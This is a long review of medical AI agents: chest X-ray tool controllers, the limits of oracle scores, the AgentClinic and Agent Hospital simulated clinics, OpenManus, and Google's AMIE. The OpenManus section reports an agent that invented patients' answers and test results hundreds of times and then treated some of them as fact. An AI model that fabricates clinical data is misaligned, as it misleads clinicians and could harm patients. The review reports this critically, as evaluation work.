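H = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

With six tools, H is 1 when three are right, 0.92 when two or four are, 0.65 when one or five are, and 0 when all or none are. The sampler draws from each group in proportion to H, but keeps a small share of unanimous cases so that the controller still gets easy ones. If all six tools are wrong, the label may be faulty or the case may be too hard for them.

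### Results on six sets of chest X-rays

Gan and colleagues trained the controller on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, then tested it on held-out images from both and on four other datasets. Each cell below gives accuracy, then F1, in percent.

| Test set | CSRL | Majority vote | CheXzero | Hulu-Med | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 85.9 / 56.3 | 76.6 / 49.0 | 76.3 / 48.9 | 72.8 / 25.2 | 68.5 / 43.6 |
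| MIMIC-CXR | 81.0 / 81.0 | 77.4 / 76.2 | 74.6 / 75.6 | 76.7 / 76.7 | 76.9 / 76.0 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 66.4 / 30.1 | 60.8 / 27.0 | 60.3 / 27.4 | 72.7 / 27.7 | 53.5 / 25.4 |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.5 / 48.2 | 93.4 / 40.9 | 90.4 / 36.2 | 86.8 / 41.1 | 93.0 / 45.5 |
| NIH-Google | 88.9 / 68.2 | 83.0 / 63.4 | 78.1 / 61.4 | 85.4 / 66.6 | 84.9 / 67.0 |
| RSNA | 77.2 / 63.0 | 74.5 / 60.2 | 68.3 / 56.3 | 79.0 / 29.1 | 73.1 / 60.2 |
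| **Average** | **82.2 / 57.8** | **77.6 / 52.8** | **74.7 / 51.0** | **78.9 / 44.4** | **75.0 / 53.0** |

CheXzero was the best single tool on average. Hulu-Med (the version with 27 billion weights) had the highest accuracy of the unified models but a lower F1 than the simple vote. On RSNA, a pneumonia test, its accuracy was 79.0% but its F1 was only 29.1%, which suggests that it missed many of the sick patients. CSRL had the highest F1 of these five systems on every set, though its accuracy on VinDr-CXR was almost the same as the vote's.

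Fixed rules fitted to the training data did badly on new sources. A rule that used the best tool for each finding scored about 80% on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR but 49.2% on RSNA. Its accuracy and F1 on RSNA were identical to CheXagent's, so it had apparently used CheXagent for pneumonia, and CheXagent failed on the new images. A logistic regression, which gives each tool a fixed weight, scored 45.9% on RSNA. CSRL scored 77.2%, which is good evidence that it learned something more flexible.

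The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from choosing between tools. The controller sees the film as well as the scores, so training could also have improved its own reading of the film. The comparison includes an untrained controller without tools, which averaged 72.9% accuracy and 25.7% F1, but not an untrained controller with the six tools or a trained one without any.

Gan and colleagues also report no measure of calibration, although the main reward is for calibrated probabilities. Calibration matters if a clinic wants to refer doubtful cases. *MedTRACE* (2026) describes another medical agent trained with a Brier loss. That agent hands a case to a human when its confidence is low or the evidence conflicts.

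The team removed parts of the method and measured the change on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14. Without oversampling, average accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points and F1 by 4.5. Without the override reward, they fell by 0.9 and 1.9. Oversampling informative cases therefore mattered more than rewarding successful overrides.

### How many tools are enough

On the same three sets, Gan and colleagues limited how many tools the controller could call for one case:

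| Most tools per case | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 54.3% |
| 4 | 77.3% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 77.3% | 54.4% |
| 6 | 77.8% | 55.8% |

Three tools provide nearly all of the gain in accuracy but only a little over half of the gain in F1. The jump from two tools to three may occur because two tools that disagree form no majority, and a third breaks the tie. With one tool, the results on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 almost exactly match CheXagent's own, so the controller seems to have called CheXagent and repeated its answer.

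The benefit of calling more tools also depends on the data. On MIMIC-CXR, using six tools instead of one did not improve accuracy (81.0% versus 81.6%). *OrchSLM* (2026) describes a similar limit for small language models answering science questions. As more models were added, the chance that at least one had the right answer kept rising, but the accuracy of the system that chose between them usually peaked at three or four models.

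### What an oracle score proves

Gan and colleagues justify combining tools partly by the accuracy of an "oracle", a hypothetical selector that always picks the right answer if any tool gave it. The oracle's accuracy rose steadily as they added tools and far exceeded that of the best single tool.

This is weak evidence that a real selector could do as well. Suppose six tools answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one is right is:

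1 − 0.5⁶ = 63/64, or about 98%

On yes-or-no questions, one tool is right whenever two disagree, so even a useless tool can raise the oracle score, which counts a question as correct if any tool answers it correctly. Two tools get a perfect oracle score if one always answers "yes" and the other always answers "no". If the tools instead answered by coin toss, a selector that had only their answers would be right half the time, because coin tosses contain no information about the patient.

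*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) gives a formula for each of the two quantities. If model m is right with probability p_m on a question and errors are independent, the probability that at least one model is right is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, while the best single choice is right with probability max p_m. For the coins, these probabilities are 98% and 50%.

Even with good tools, a selector may be unable to reach oracle accuracy. Three tools that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, have an oracle accuracy of 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, but their majority vote is right only 89.6% of the time. If each tool is equally reliable for every patient, half the patients are sick, and the selector sees only the three answers, no rule is more accurate than the majority vote. Closing the 9.6-point gap would require more information, such as signs in the image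 that one of the tools is likely to fail.

The ideal policy in Gan and colleagues' formula can use only the image, the question and the tools' outputs, so random guesses would not help it. The oracle accuracies they use to support the formula measure something else, because the oracle already knows the answer.

Experiments with general language models show how large the difference can be. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small models on four benchmarks. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points. They also tested routers, which pick one model for each question, but the strongest recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that lead. On one set of science questions, the best model scored 87.3% and the oracle 97.0%, while routing gained 1.4 points. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, asked a language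 model to route questions among 15 models. The router chose the best single model every time, so it gained nothing over using that model alone.

Those routers had to choose before any answers were available. CSRL's controller has more information, including the film and the tools' scores, and its lead over CheXzero shows that part of the gap can be closed. An oracle score is still useful as a ceiling because, as Chen points out, a system that always repeats one member's answer cannot be right when every member is wrong. A low oracle score would therefore be a reason to look for better tools before training a selector.

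### Three other ways to learn from tool use

*Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* presents a chest X-ray agent that learns by trial and error which tool to trust for each type of question. In *X-Ragent*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) penalize their agent for calling tools and reward it for interpreting measurements correctly. EATS, from Li and colleagues, stores past tool calls without changing the model's weights. The table compares each with the closest available control.

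| System | What it learns from | Test | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-expertise-aware agent | 1 for a right answer, plus 0.1 each for valid tool-call and answer formats | CheXbench | 69.6% (same controller and tools, no training) | 73.8% |
| X-Ragent | Reward for a right answer, adjusted for tool use and measurements | ChestAgentBench | 67.4% (same trained model, tools off) | 71.7% |
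| EATS with Qwen3-VL 32B | The controller's own grades for past tool calls | ChestAgentBench | 64.0% (same controller and tools, no memory) | 65.2% |

The tool-expertise-aware agent uses the same controller as CSRL but only two tools, MedGemma 4B and Lingshu 7B. On their own, they scored 66.7% and 70.2%. During training, the controller is instructed to pick one at random when the tools disagree, so that it doesn't favor the tool that writes more. The reward then shows which choice was right.

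When the tools disagreed and one was right, the trained agent chose correctly 63.8% of the time, up from 57.5% before training. There were about 174 such conflicts, judging from the published percentages. Based on the tools' overall scores, always siding with Lingshu would have been right in about 56% of them. Little of the improvement came from the OpenI questions, which make up about two-thirds of the conflicts. On those, the trained agent was right 56.3% of the time and the untrained one 55.5%, a difference of one question.

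X-Ragent starts from Qwen3-VL-8B and works in two turns. It first looks at the film and can request up to five optional calls, which locate a region, enlarge it or look up how a disease appears on X-rays. The lookup queries another language model, so its answer is also fallible. It then receives the results and answers. The full reward is:

R = F + A × (1 + 0.5M − 0.05T)

F is −1 if the output is malformed and 0 otherwise. A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. M is the average score for how consistently the answer interprets the relevant measurements, and T is the number of optional calls. A right answer that interprets the measurements correctly and uses two calls scores 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. A right answer with five calls and no relevant measurement scores 0.75. A wrong answer gets no reward, however well it uses the tools. When the team added the measurement bonus and the penalty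 for calls without multiplying them by A, accuracy on ChestAgentBench was 69.8% instead of 71.7%.

Separate software, not the controller, decides whether to trust a measurement. It calculates the cardiothoracic ratio and two other measurements, and withholds them if the film isn't a PA view or the outlines fail a quality check. In one case, it blocked a ratio of 1.79, which would mean a heart wider than the chest. The check withheld measurements for 31% of inputs but produced a net gain of only six questions out of 2,500. It can also miss a plausible error, and the controller would then receive a reward for agreeing with the wrong number if the final answer was right.

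X-Ragent called optional tools on 64.9% of the questions its original model answered wrongly and 43.6% of those it answered correctly. Calling every optional tool on every question gave slightly lower accuracy (71.0%) than letting X-Ragent choose. But most of X-Ragent's improvement came from training, which raised accuracy from the original model's 55.1% to 67.4% with tools switched off. GPT-5.5 without tools scores well above X-Ragent on this benchmark.

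EATS can work with a commercial model like GPT-5.5, whose weights a hospital cannot change. After each case, the controller grades every tool call from −1 to 1 on five criteria:

- whether the result was relevant
- whether it added information
- whether it helped separate possible diagnoses
- whether the reasoning used it faithfully
- whether it fitted the final answer

The memory stores the average grade with the tool's name and inputs. For a new case, the software retrieves up to three very similar past cases and adds their grades to the controller's input. It found a match for only 33% of the ChestAgentBench cases, which limits how much the memory can help.

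With self-grading, a tool that misleads the controller can still score well on the last two criteria, because the reasoning used its result and the answer agreed with it. Li and colleagues tested this by grading the calls with the true answers instead, and accuracy was almost the same (65.1% against 65.2%). Self-grading may therefore be good enough, or the exact grades may matter less than giving the controller similar cases. A test with shuffled grades could show which explanation is right. A memory built only from other X-ray datasets also raised accuracy on ChestAgentBench from 64.0% to 64.7%, so the memory carried over to new data to some extent.

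### Checking each result before the controller sees it

Zhang and colleagues object that learning how much to trust a tool doesn't tell the agent whether a particular result is right. The objection applies most clearly to the tool-expertise-aware agent. CSRL's controller judges each case separately, but its tools return only scores, so it has no outline to compare with the film.

One alternative needs no training. Each tool's result becomes a card that shows the evidence, such as outlines of the optic cup and disc drawn on a retinal photograph. A second copy of the model compares the cards with the original image and selects which ones to pass to the answering model. This second copy isn't given the answering model's reasoning, so it can't favor results that support that model's tentative diagnosis.

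A filter like this could help merely by giving the model less to read. To test for that, the team built a random filter that passed on the same number of cards for each case. On the glaucoma photographs, the results were:

| Cards the model receives | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6% |
| All three | 62.7% |
| Random selection of the same size | 63.7% |
| Checker's selection | 73.0% |

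The checker's gain therefore came from which cards it selected. It let through 76% to 87% of the accurate outlines, but only about one in five of those whose cup-to-disc ratio was off by more than 0.10. The gain was much smaller where the tools were mostly useful. For pneumonia on children's chest X-rays, the checker's selection scored 83.7%, compared with 82.1% for all cards and 67.6% for none.

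The glaucoma test used three general segmentation tools that often outlined the cup badly. MedAgent-Pro reached 90.4% on photographs from the same collection with a tool trained to outline the cup and disc. The two systems differ in other ways, including their controllers and the signs they check, but the gap suggests that a developer with several poor tools may gain more by training a good one than by learning to choose among them.

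## Testing and training doctor agents in simulated clinics

MedAgent-Pro and the chest X-ray agents start with an image and a question. A doctor may start with only a complaint of chest pain, and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Letting an untested program practice this on real patients would be unsafe, so researchers have built simulated clinics in which language models play the patients. AgentClinic tests doctor agents in such a clinic, and Agent Hospital uses one to improve them.

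### Four roles in AgentClinic

*AgentClinic*, whose final version appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026, uses four language-model agents in each case. A case file contains all the facts about the patient, and each agent sees only its own part.

| Agent | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A short task, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain | Asks questions, orders tests and gives a diagnosis |
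| Patient | Symptoms, medical history and habits, but not the diagnosis | Answers in one to three sentences |
| Measurement | Examination findings and test results | Returns the results the doctor requests |
| Moderator | The correct diagnosis and the doctor's answer | Decides whether they are the same disease |

The benchmark scores only the doctor. In most experiments, GPT-4 plays the other three roles.

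One case file describes a 45-year-old smoker whose chest tightened while he was walking his dog. His heart tracing is normal, and so is his troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. His D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, is high, and a CT scan shows a clot in an artery of the lung. The doctor agent receives this finding, written as text, only if it orders the scan, so an agent that stops after the heart tracing has to guess the diagnosis.

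The doctor agent usually has 20 turns, and each question or test request uses one. After the last turn, it must give a diagnosis in its own words, so the moderator has to recognize, for example, that "PE" means pulmonary embolism. The moderator only marks the diagnosis as correct or incorrect, so the agent gets no credit for sensible questions if its diagnosis is wrong.

The instructions in an earlier version of *AgentClinic* let the measurement agent report normal readings for any test missing from the case file. The file for the man with the lung clot has no leg ultrasound, so a doctor agent that sensibly ordered one to look for the source of the clot could receive an invented normal result.

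Images appear only in a set of 120 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor agent either receives the image at the start or has to request it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly diagnosed 37.2% of the cases when it had the image from the start and 35.4% when it had to request it. GPT-4 scored 27.7% and 25.4%. The doctor model reads the image without segmentation or measuring software. In the other sets, the agent gets scan results as text, so those cases don't test whether it can interpret a scan.

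### From exam question to consultation

The main set has 215 cases based on MedQA exam questions. GPT-4 turned each question into a case file, and the developers checked the files. The table compares accuracy in these consultations with the plain exam scores that *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports for the whole MedQA test.

| Model | Exam questions | Simulated consultations | Drop in percentage points |
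|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 34.2% | 54.0 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 51.6% | 26.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.7 |

GPT-4o had the best exam score of the three but the worst consultation score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest consultation score, 62.1%, while Llama 2 scored 4.5%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may score very differently.

The *AgentClinic* project page concludes that fixed exam questions greatly overestimate clinical competence. But in the simulated consultations, the doctor agent has to gather the facts and no longer has a list of possible answers, and either change could contribute to the drop in accuracy. Giving a model the whole case file without answer options would separate the two effects. In *AgentClinic*, GPT-4 obtained 67% of the relevant facts on average, 72% when its diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong. The difference is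 small, so missing facts probably explain only part of the drop.

The number of turns had a larger effect. GPT-4 scored 25% with 10 turns, 38% with 15 and 52% with 20, then fell to 48% with 25 and 43% with 30. With few turns, it sometimes gave no diagnosis. The developers suspect that longer conversations gave the model too much text to handle well.

Three physicians working under the same rules averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 percentage points. That range is too wide to show whether they did better or worse than the leading models.

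### Adding biases

The team also wrote 23 biases into the agents' instructions. With one bias, the patient has read about the symptoms online and is convinced they mean cancer. With another, the doctor has just heard of a similar case that turned out to be cancer. Other biases make patients and doctors distrust each other because of race, gender, religion or education.

With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy fell from 52% to 48% when the patient had a cognitive bias, such as a fixed belief about the diagnosis. In the other conditions, accuracy stayed between 50% and 51%. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor had a cognitive bias. In some conversations, it focused on a recent diagnosis and ignored new symptoms.

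In the gender-bias test, GPT-4 openly refused to follow the biased instruction in 25 of 215 conversations. The test therefore partly measures how willing a model is to play a biased role, rather than how biased it would be without the instruction, so GPT-4's steadier scores do not prove that it is less biased.

After each consultation, the patient agent also rated the doctor from 1 to 10. Patients who had diagnosed themselves online reported 4.7 points less confidence in the doctor. Some of the other ratings are circular. One patient agent's instructions said it did not trust the doctor's judgment because the doctor had attended a low-ranked medical school. When asked how likely it was to return, it answered 2 and cited the school.

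### Notes, searches and reflection

*AgentClinic* lists six tools, none of which measures anything in an image. Only three fit this report's definition of a tool. Two of these are searches, one of 18 medical textbooks and one of web sources such as PubMed and Wikipedia, and the model decides when to search and for what. The third is a notebook that carries over from case to case. After a correct diagnosis, the model writes a short lesson in it, and the software later retrieves lessons from similar cases. The other three tools on the list are prompts that tell the model to reason step by step, to do so with a worked example, or to reflect on its reasoning.

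The effects varied widely between models:

- **Llama 3 70B** gained 19.7 percentage points with the notebook and reached 41.1%. This is the relative gain of 92% in the paper's abstract.
- **GPT-4o** did best with the notebook (43.0%), and **GPT-4** with web search (43.9%).
- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** also did best with the notebook (56.1%).
- **GPT-3.5** lost accuracy with every tool, most of all with the textbook search.

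In the tool experiment, the best scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 are lower than the 62.1% and 51.6% they achieved in the main comparison, so the experiment must have had a different baseline. Most of its percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 107, the number the team prepared in each of seven languages. GPT-4 scored 40.2% on the English cases. If the tool experiment used those cases, web search gave GPT-4 only four more correct diagnoses.

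Llama 3 gained as much from reflection, which stores nothing, as from the notebook. Its main problem may therefore have been how it conducted the consultation rather than a lack of experience. One stored note is just a reminder that the timing of symptoms is informative. The notebook also requires feedback after every case on whether the diagnosis was right, which real clinics often get much later or never.

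### Learning from simulated patients in Agent Hospital

Agent Hospital, from Tsinghua University, relies much more on memory. It simulates 21 clinical departments that treat 339 diseases. To create a patient, the software picks a disease, and a language model uses an encyclopedia entry to write the patient's details, history, symptoms and test reports. Another agent checks the result against medical knowledge. Because the software starts from the disease, it has the correct diagnosis for every patient without a doctor having to label the case.

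The doctor agent chooses examinations, makes a diagnosis and recommends treatment. Its weights never change. Everything it learns goes into two collections of text:

- The **case base** stores decisions that turned out to be right. It also holds quiz questions that a language model wrote from medical documents.
- The **experience base** stores lessons from mistakes. After a wrong answer, the agent compares it with the right one and writes a rule. The software tries the rule on other questions and discards it if it leads to a wrong diagnosis.

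For each new patient, the software retrieves similar cases and relevant rules and adds them to the model's input. In one example, a 55-year-old man has red, blistered skin. The software finds an earlier patient with shingles and a rule that people over 50 are more likely to get it, and the doctor agent diagnoses shingles.

Agent Hospital is in one respect a model with retrieval, because its doctor agent does not decide when to search its memory. The agent's only outside actions are simulated examinations, whose results a language model has written in advance, and it has no imaging software. MEISSA instead trains successful simulated consultations into the model's weights.

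Li and colleagues had the doctor agents treat 20,000 patients in each department, or 420,000 in total, and tested them on 200 new patients per department. Accuracy in choosing examinations rose from 66.1% to 98.8%, and diagnostic accuracy from 77.0% to 95.3%. In a longer run, the respiratory doctor treated 50,000 patients but improved most over the first 10,000. Accuracy in cardiology dropped temporarily after 12,000 patients, and the team thinks unhelpful rules may have been the cause.

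The test patients came from the same generator as the training patients, which makes these scores much less impressive. Each department covered about 16 diseases, with an average of around 1,200 training patients per disease, so a new patient probably resembled many in the memory. The doctor agent also chose from a list of candidate diseases, whereas a real patient may have an illness that is not on the list, or have two illnesses at once.

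The team then tested whether the memory helped on real exam questions from MedQA. The table includes Medprompt, an earlier method that shows the model similar questions with worked answers.

| Language model | Alone | With Medprompt | With Agent Hospital's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 89.5% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| o1-preview | 95.1% | 95.4% | 96.2% |

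The memory helped every model, but the gain shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to about 1 for o1-preview, and the lead over Medprompt was always less than 1 point. Some of the gain may come from the quiz questions rather than the simulated patients. The best evidence that the patients mattered is that accuracy on respiratory exam questions tended to rise as the respiratory doctor treated more patients. Li and colleagues call this result preliminary.

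Later simulations produced smaller improvements. In *OpenHospital* (2026), diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.1% to 57.3% over 22 batches of training. *MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) gave a doctor agent the memory from a series of 500 cases and tested it on 200 others. Consultations became 0.9 turns shorter, and a combined score for quality and cost rose by 0.048. Each turn saved adds 0.02 to that score, so shorter consultations account for about 0.018 of the gain.

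### OpenManus and Manus

Manus is a commercial general-purpose agent that can browse the web, run code and edit files. OpenManus is its open-source counterpart. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, with Meta's Llama-4 as the controller of OpenManus. They could test only OpenManus in the AgentClinic simulation, because outside software cannot run Manus there.

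| Test | Llama-4 alone | Original OpenManus | Best adapted OpenManus | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, exam cases | 51.4% | 48.1% | 60.3% | – |
| AgentClinic, hospital records | 21.0% | 24.0% | 28.0% | – |
| AgentClinic, image at the start | 25.0% | 19.2% | 27.5% | – |
| AgentClinic, image on request | 30.0% | 17.5% | 29.2% | – |
| MedAgentsBench, hard medical questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | – | 16.1% |
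| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and medicine (text) | 5.0% | 8.6% | – | 7.7% |

Of the gains over Llama-4 in the table, only the one on MedAgentsBench was statistically significant. The 8.9-point gain on AgentClinic's exam cases came only partly from tools. Instructions to act as a physician's assistant, together with worked examples, raised OpenManus from 48.1% to 56.5%, and encouraging tool use added another 3.8 points. Llama-4 ran without worked examples, so this is not a clean comparison with the backbone model alone.

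Token use and running time rose much more than accuracy. On the exam cases, the best version of OpenManus made almost ten web searches per case. It used 168,957 tokens and took 69 seconds per case, compared with 14,576 tokens and 32 seconds for Llama-4 alone. It made one more correct diagnosis in every 11 cases, so each additional correct diagnosis took roughly 1.7 million extra tokens. On MedAgentsBench, the original OpenManus used about 100 times as many tokens as Llama-4.

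The best version of OpenManus also invented patients' answers or test results 461 times in the 214 exam cases that Liu and colleagues used. The doctor agent went on to treat 94 of these inventions as fact, which affected 77 cases. Diagnoses were not significantly less accurate in those cases, but an invented potassium level could harm a patient if it reached the medical record.

Some models score very low because they don't finish the task. GPT-4.1 scored 1.4% on AgentClinic's exam cases but 28.8% on MedAgentsBench, where it beat Llama-4. It gave no diagnosis in more than 93% of the image cases. MedGemma never gave a diagnosis in AgentClinic, although it had played the doctor in Google's own tests. A low score may therefore mean that a model works badly with the test software, not that it lacks medical knowledge.

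### From simulated skill to real skill

We can expect a doctor agent that does well in simulation to do well with real patients only if the simulated patients talk like real ones. Most simulated patients talk in a more orderly way. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) made simulated patients forgetful, vague, anxious or reluctant to disclose sensitive facts, while a second program checked their replies against the medical record. All seven doctor models tested became less accurate. Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, and the much smaller Mistral-7B from 58.0% to 33.5%. In one example, a patient with pneumonia rambles about a family trip, which could lead the doctor model to look for a tropical infection. But the team chose how severe each problem would be, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy would fall with real patients.

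Three physicians in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) found vaguer simulated patients more convincing. They compared two simulators in 41 dialogues, and preferred the vaguer patient in 46.3% and the standard one in 24.4%. But a convincing reply may differ from what real patients say. *The Average Patient* (2026) criticizes tests of simulated psychiatric patients for asking raters whether a conversation is plausible instead of comparing it with real people's answers. Privacy makes real conversations hard to obtain, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares language models with human actors.

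AgentClinic addresses the realism objection with a reader study in which three people with medical degrees rated 20 conversations. The average realism scores out of 10 were 6.7 for the patient, 6.2 for the doctor and 6.3 for the test results. The raters complained that patients talked too much and repeated the doctor's questions. Judging by the initials in the paper, all three raters were among its authors. The developers warn against generalizing from so few clinicians.

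The cases also have to be new to the model. MedQA and the journal cases are public, and the developers acknowledge that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have trained on MedQA. They argue that a consultation breaks the direct link between a question and its answer, and that exam scores only weakly predict scores in AgentClinic. Memorization is therefore less likely to help, but a model could still recognize a case from a few unusual details.

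Their stronger reply is a set of 200 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records that researchers can use only after completing a training course. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.9% on these cases and GPT-4 scored 34.0%. Real records make the illnesses and test results more realistic, but a language model still plays the patient. The cases are also simpler than most in the database, because the developers took the first 200 of the roughly 6,000 patients who had only one diagnosis. The other 34,000 or so had several.

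Another assumption is that the models in the other roles do not distort the score. As the doctor, GPT-4 scored 52% when it also played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did and 46% when Mixtral did. The developers suspect that a doctor model has an advantage when the same model plays the patient. GPT-3.5's results don't support this, since it scored 37% with itself as the patient and 38% with GPT-4. The developers also offer a simpler explanation, that GPT-4 reveals more when it plays the patient. The differences are also small enough to be partly chance. The developers recommend testing each doctor agent with several patient models.

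They did not test how much the scores depend on the moderator. They cite research in which language-model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but that research was about general preferences between answers, not diagnoses. Mansouri and colleagues checked their own scoring method more directly, and it matched human decisions on 96 of 100 pairs of diagnoses.

Even if all these assumptions hold, a better score in the simulation may not mean better care for real patients, and neither project tested whether it does. Li and colleagues call MedQA the "real world", but AgentClinic's results show that such exam scores are a poor guide even to performance in simulated consultations. The AgentClinic developers also cite research showing that licensing exam scores poorly predict how well young doctors perform. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* states that success in simulated cases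 "does not establish clinical validity". Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, has similar doubts about the results of two newer systems, MIRA and AMIE.

Failures in a simulation are more informative than successes, because an agent that invents test results even when a simulated patient is orderly is not ready to treat real patients who are confused. To find out whether success in simulation carries over to real patients, researchers would have to test several doctor agents with both kinds of patient, under a physician's supervision, and check whether the same agents perform best in both settings.

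## Gathering evidence from patients and hospital records

In ordinary care, much of the evidence for a diagnosis has to be gathered from a conversation or a long hospital record. Google's AMIE interviews patients to collect it. MIRA, from a team based mainly in Heidelberg and Dresden, also orders tests and treatments in a test copy of a hospital record system. ClinSeekAgent, from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Nvidia, searches raw records for facts that most benchmarks supply with the question.

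### How AMIE developed

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* in 2025, presented the first version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which interviewed patients by text chat. Google trained it on simulated consultations, with automated feedback to speed up learning. The team then compared it with primary care physicians in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a test format from medical schools in which trained actors play patients. Across 159 scenarios, AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

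The next version can request and interpret images, such as a photograph of a rash. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes software that steers Gemini 2.0 Flash, a publicly available Google model, through history-taking, diagnosis and management. At each stage the model records the information it has about the patient and its level of uncertainty, and these notes determine whether it requests an image or moves on. In a randomized, double-blind comparison, specialists rated it as good as or better than primary care physicians at handling such images.

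A third version manages a disease after the diagnosis, and it splits the work between two agents. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), Google fine-tuned the dialogue agent, which talks to the patient, on simulated conversations covering one or several visits. The planning agent works from prompts. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), explains how it writes a plan:

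1. It generates search queries and retrieves matching clinical guidelines.
2. It reads hundreds of pages of them together with the notes from all the patient's visits.
3. It drafts four plans and combines them into one list of tests and treatments, each with a citation to the guideline behind it.

The versions therefore differ in how much they rely on training:

| Version of AMIE | Medical skill from extra training | What it receives while it runs |
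|---|---|---|
| Text dialogue | Interviewing and diagnosis | The patient's answers |
| Images | None described; software steers a general model | Answers and images |
| Disease management | Conversation | Answers and guidelines |
| Video | None described; prompts direct general models | Speech and live video |

A clinic could update the planning agent by replacing a guideline, but fixing a flaw in how the dialogue agent interviews patients would probably require retraining. The planning agent chooses its own search terms, like an agent with a search tool, but it always searches first in a fixed sequence of steps. This version therefore falls between a model with retrieval and a full medical agent.

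### Three visits with 21 physicians

The *Nature* study of June 2026 compared this version with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that actors played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each time, the actor had three text chats about two days apart, so that new test results or side effects could force a change of plan. There were 600 chats in total.

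Specialists judged AMIE's overall management reasoning to be as good as the physicians'. Its plans scored significantly higher for precision and agreement with guidelines (Schaekermann, 2026, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help*).

The second result is less impressive than the first. Nature Asia, the journal's regional press office, notes that the scenarios reflect guidance from NICE, the UK body that sets treatment standards, and from *BMJ Best Practice*. AMIE is designed to look up and cite guidelines, while a physician may depart from one for a good reason, as Julie Jacko, a health informatics professor at Edinburgh, objects in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*. Jacko adds that many of AMIE's gains were in how precise and complete the plans were, with less difference in whether they were clinically correct. The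 tie on overall reasoning is less affected by the guideline problem, and is still a strong result for a system that had only a text chat to work with.

Google also built RxQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medicines, which pharmacists checked. AMIE beat the physicians on the harder questions. But Wei Xing, a mathematician at Sheffield, points out in the same collection of reactions that general-purpose models without clinical training scored about as well as AMIE on one of the paper's benchmarks. Xing suspects that AMIE's advantage comes mostly from the general progress of language models. This is plausible for factual questions, which a general model can answer from what it learned in training, but less clear for three linked visits. To test it on the visits, Google would have to give a general model the same guidelines and actors.

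### Consultations by video

Physicians seldom treat patients by text chat, so the earlier studies may have underestimated physicians. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) compared physicians and AI when both could see and hear the patient.

Because a video call requires quick replies, the system divides the work among three agents that run at the same time. The Talker answers the patient using the whole conversation but only the last five seconds of video. The Perception agent analyzes a longer stretch of video and keeps a list of its findings, so a cough in the first minute can still be considered at the end of the call. The Planner updates the possible diagnoses and the next goals at most once every ten seconds. Because the Talker never waits for the other two, the average delay fell to 2.6 seconds, from 21.4 seconds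 in an earlier Google system. However, the Talker may speak before the Planner has processed the patient's latest answer.

Fifteen actors played 100 scenarios with AMIE by video, AMIE by text, and ten physicians by video. Twenty other physicians then scored each consultation on a 20-point checklist written for that case.

| Share of checklist points earned | AMIE by video | Physicians by video |
|---|---|---|
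| History-taking | 86% | 78% |
| Observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
| Treatment planning | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 68% |
| **All points** | **83%** | **68%** |

AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of the scenarios, compared with 77% for the physicians. AMIE's first three diagnoses included the correct one in 98% of the scenarios, compared with 90% for the physicians, but this smaller difference could be due to chance.

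The largest gap between AMIE and the physicians was in examination. AMIE systematically asked patients to move a joint or press on their abdomen, while the physicians mostly asked questions, perhaps because they are used to examining people in person. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how often such exercises over video are worth the patient's time. One reason to doubt their value is that the text version's diagnoses were about as accurate as the video version's, even though it earned 75% of the points and lost most of the rest in observation and examination. Most of the scenarios could be solved by asking questions, so scenarios in which the video contradicts what the patient says would better test what video adds.

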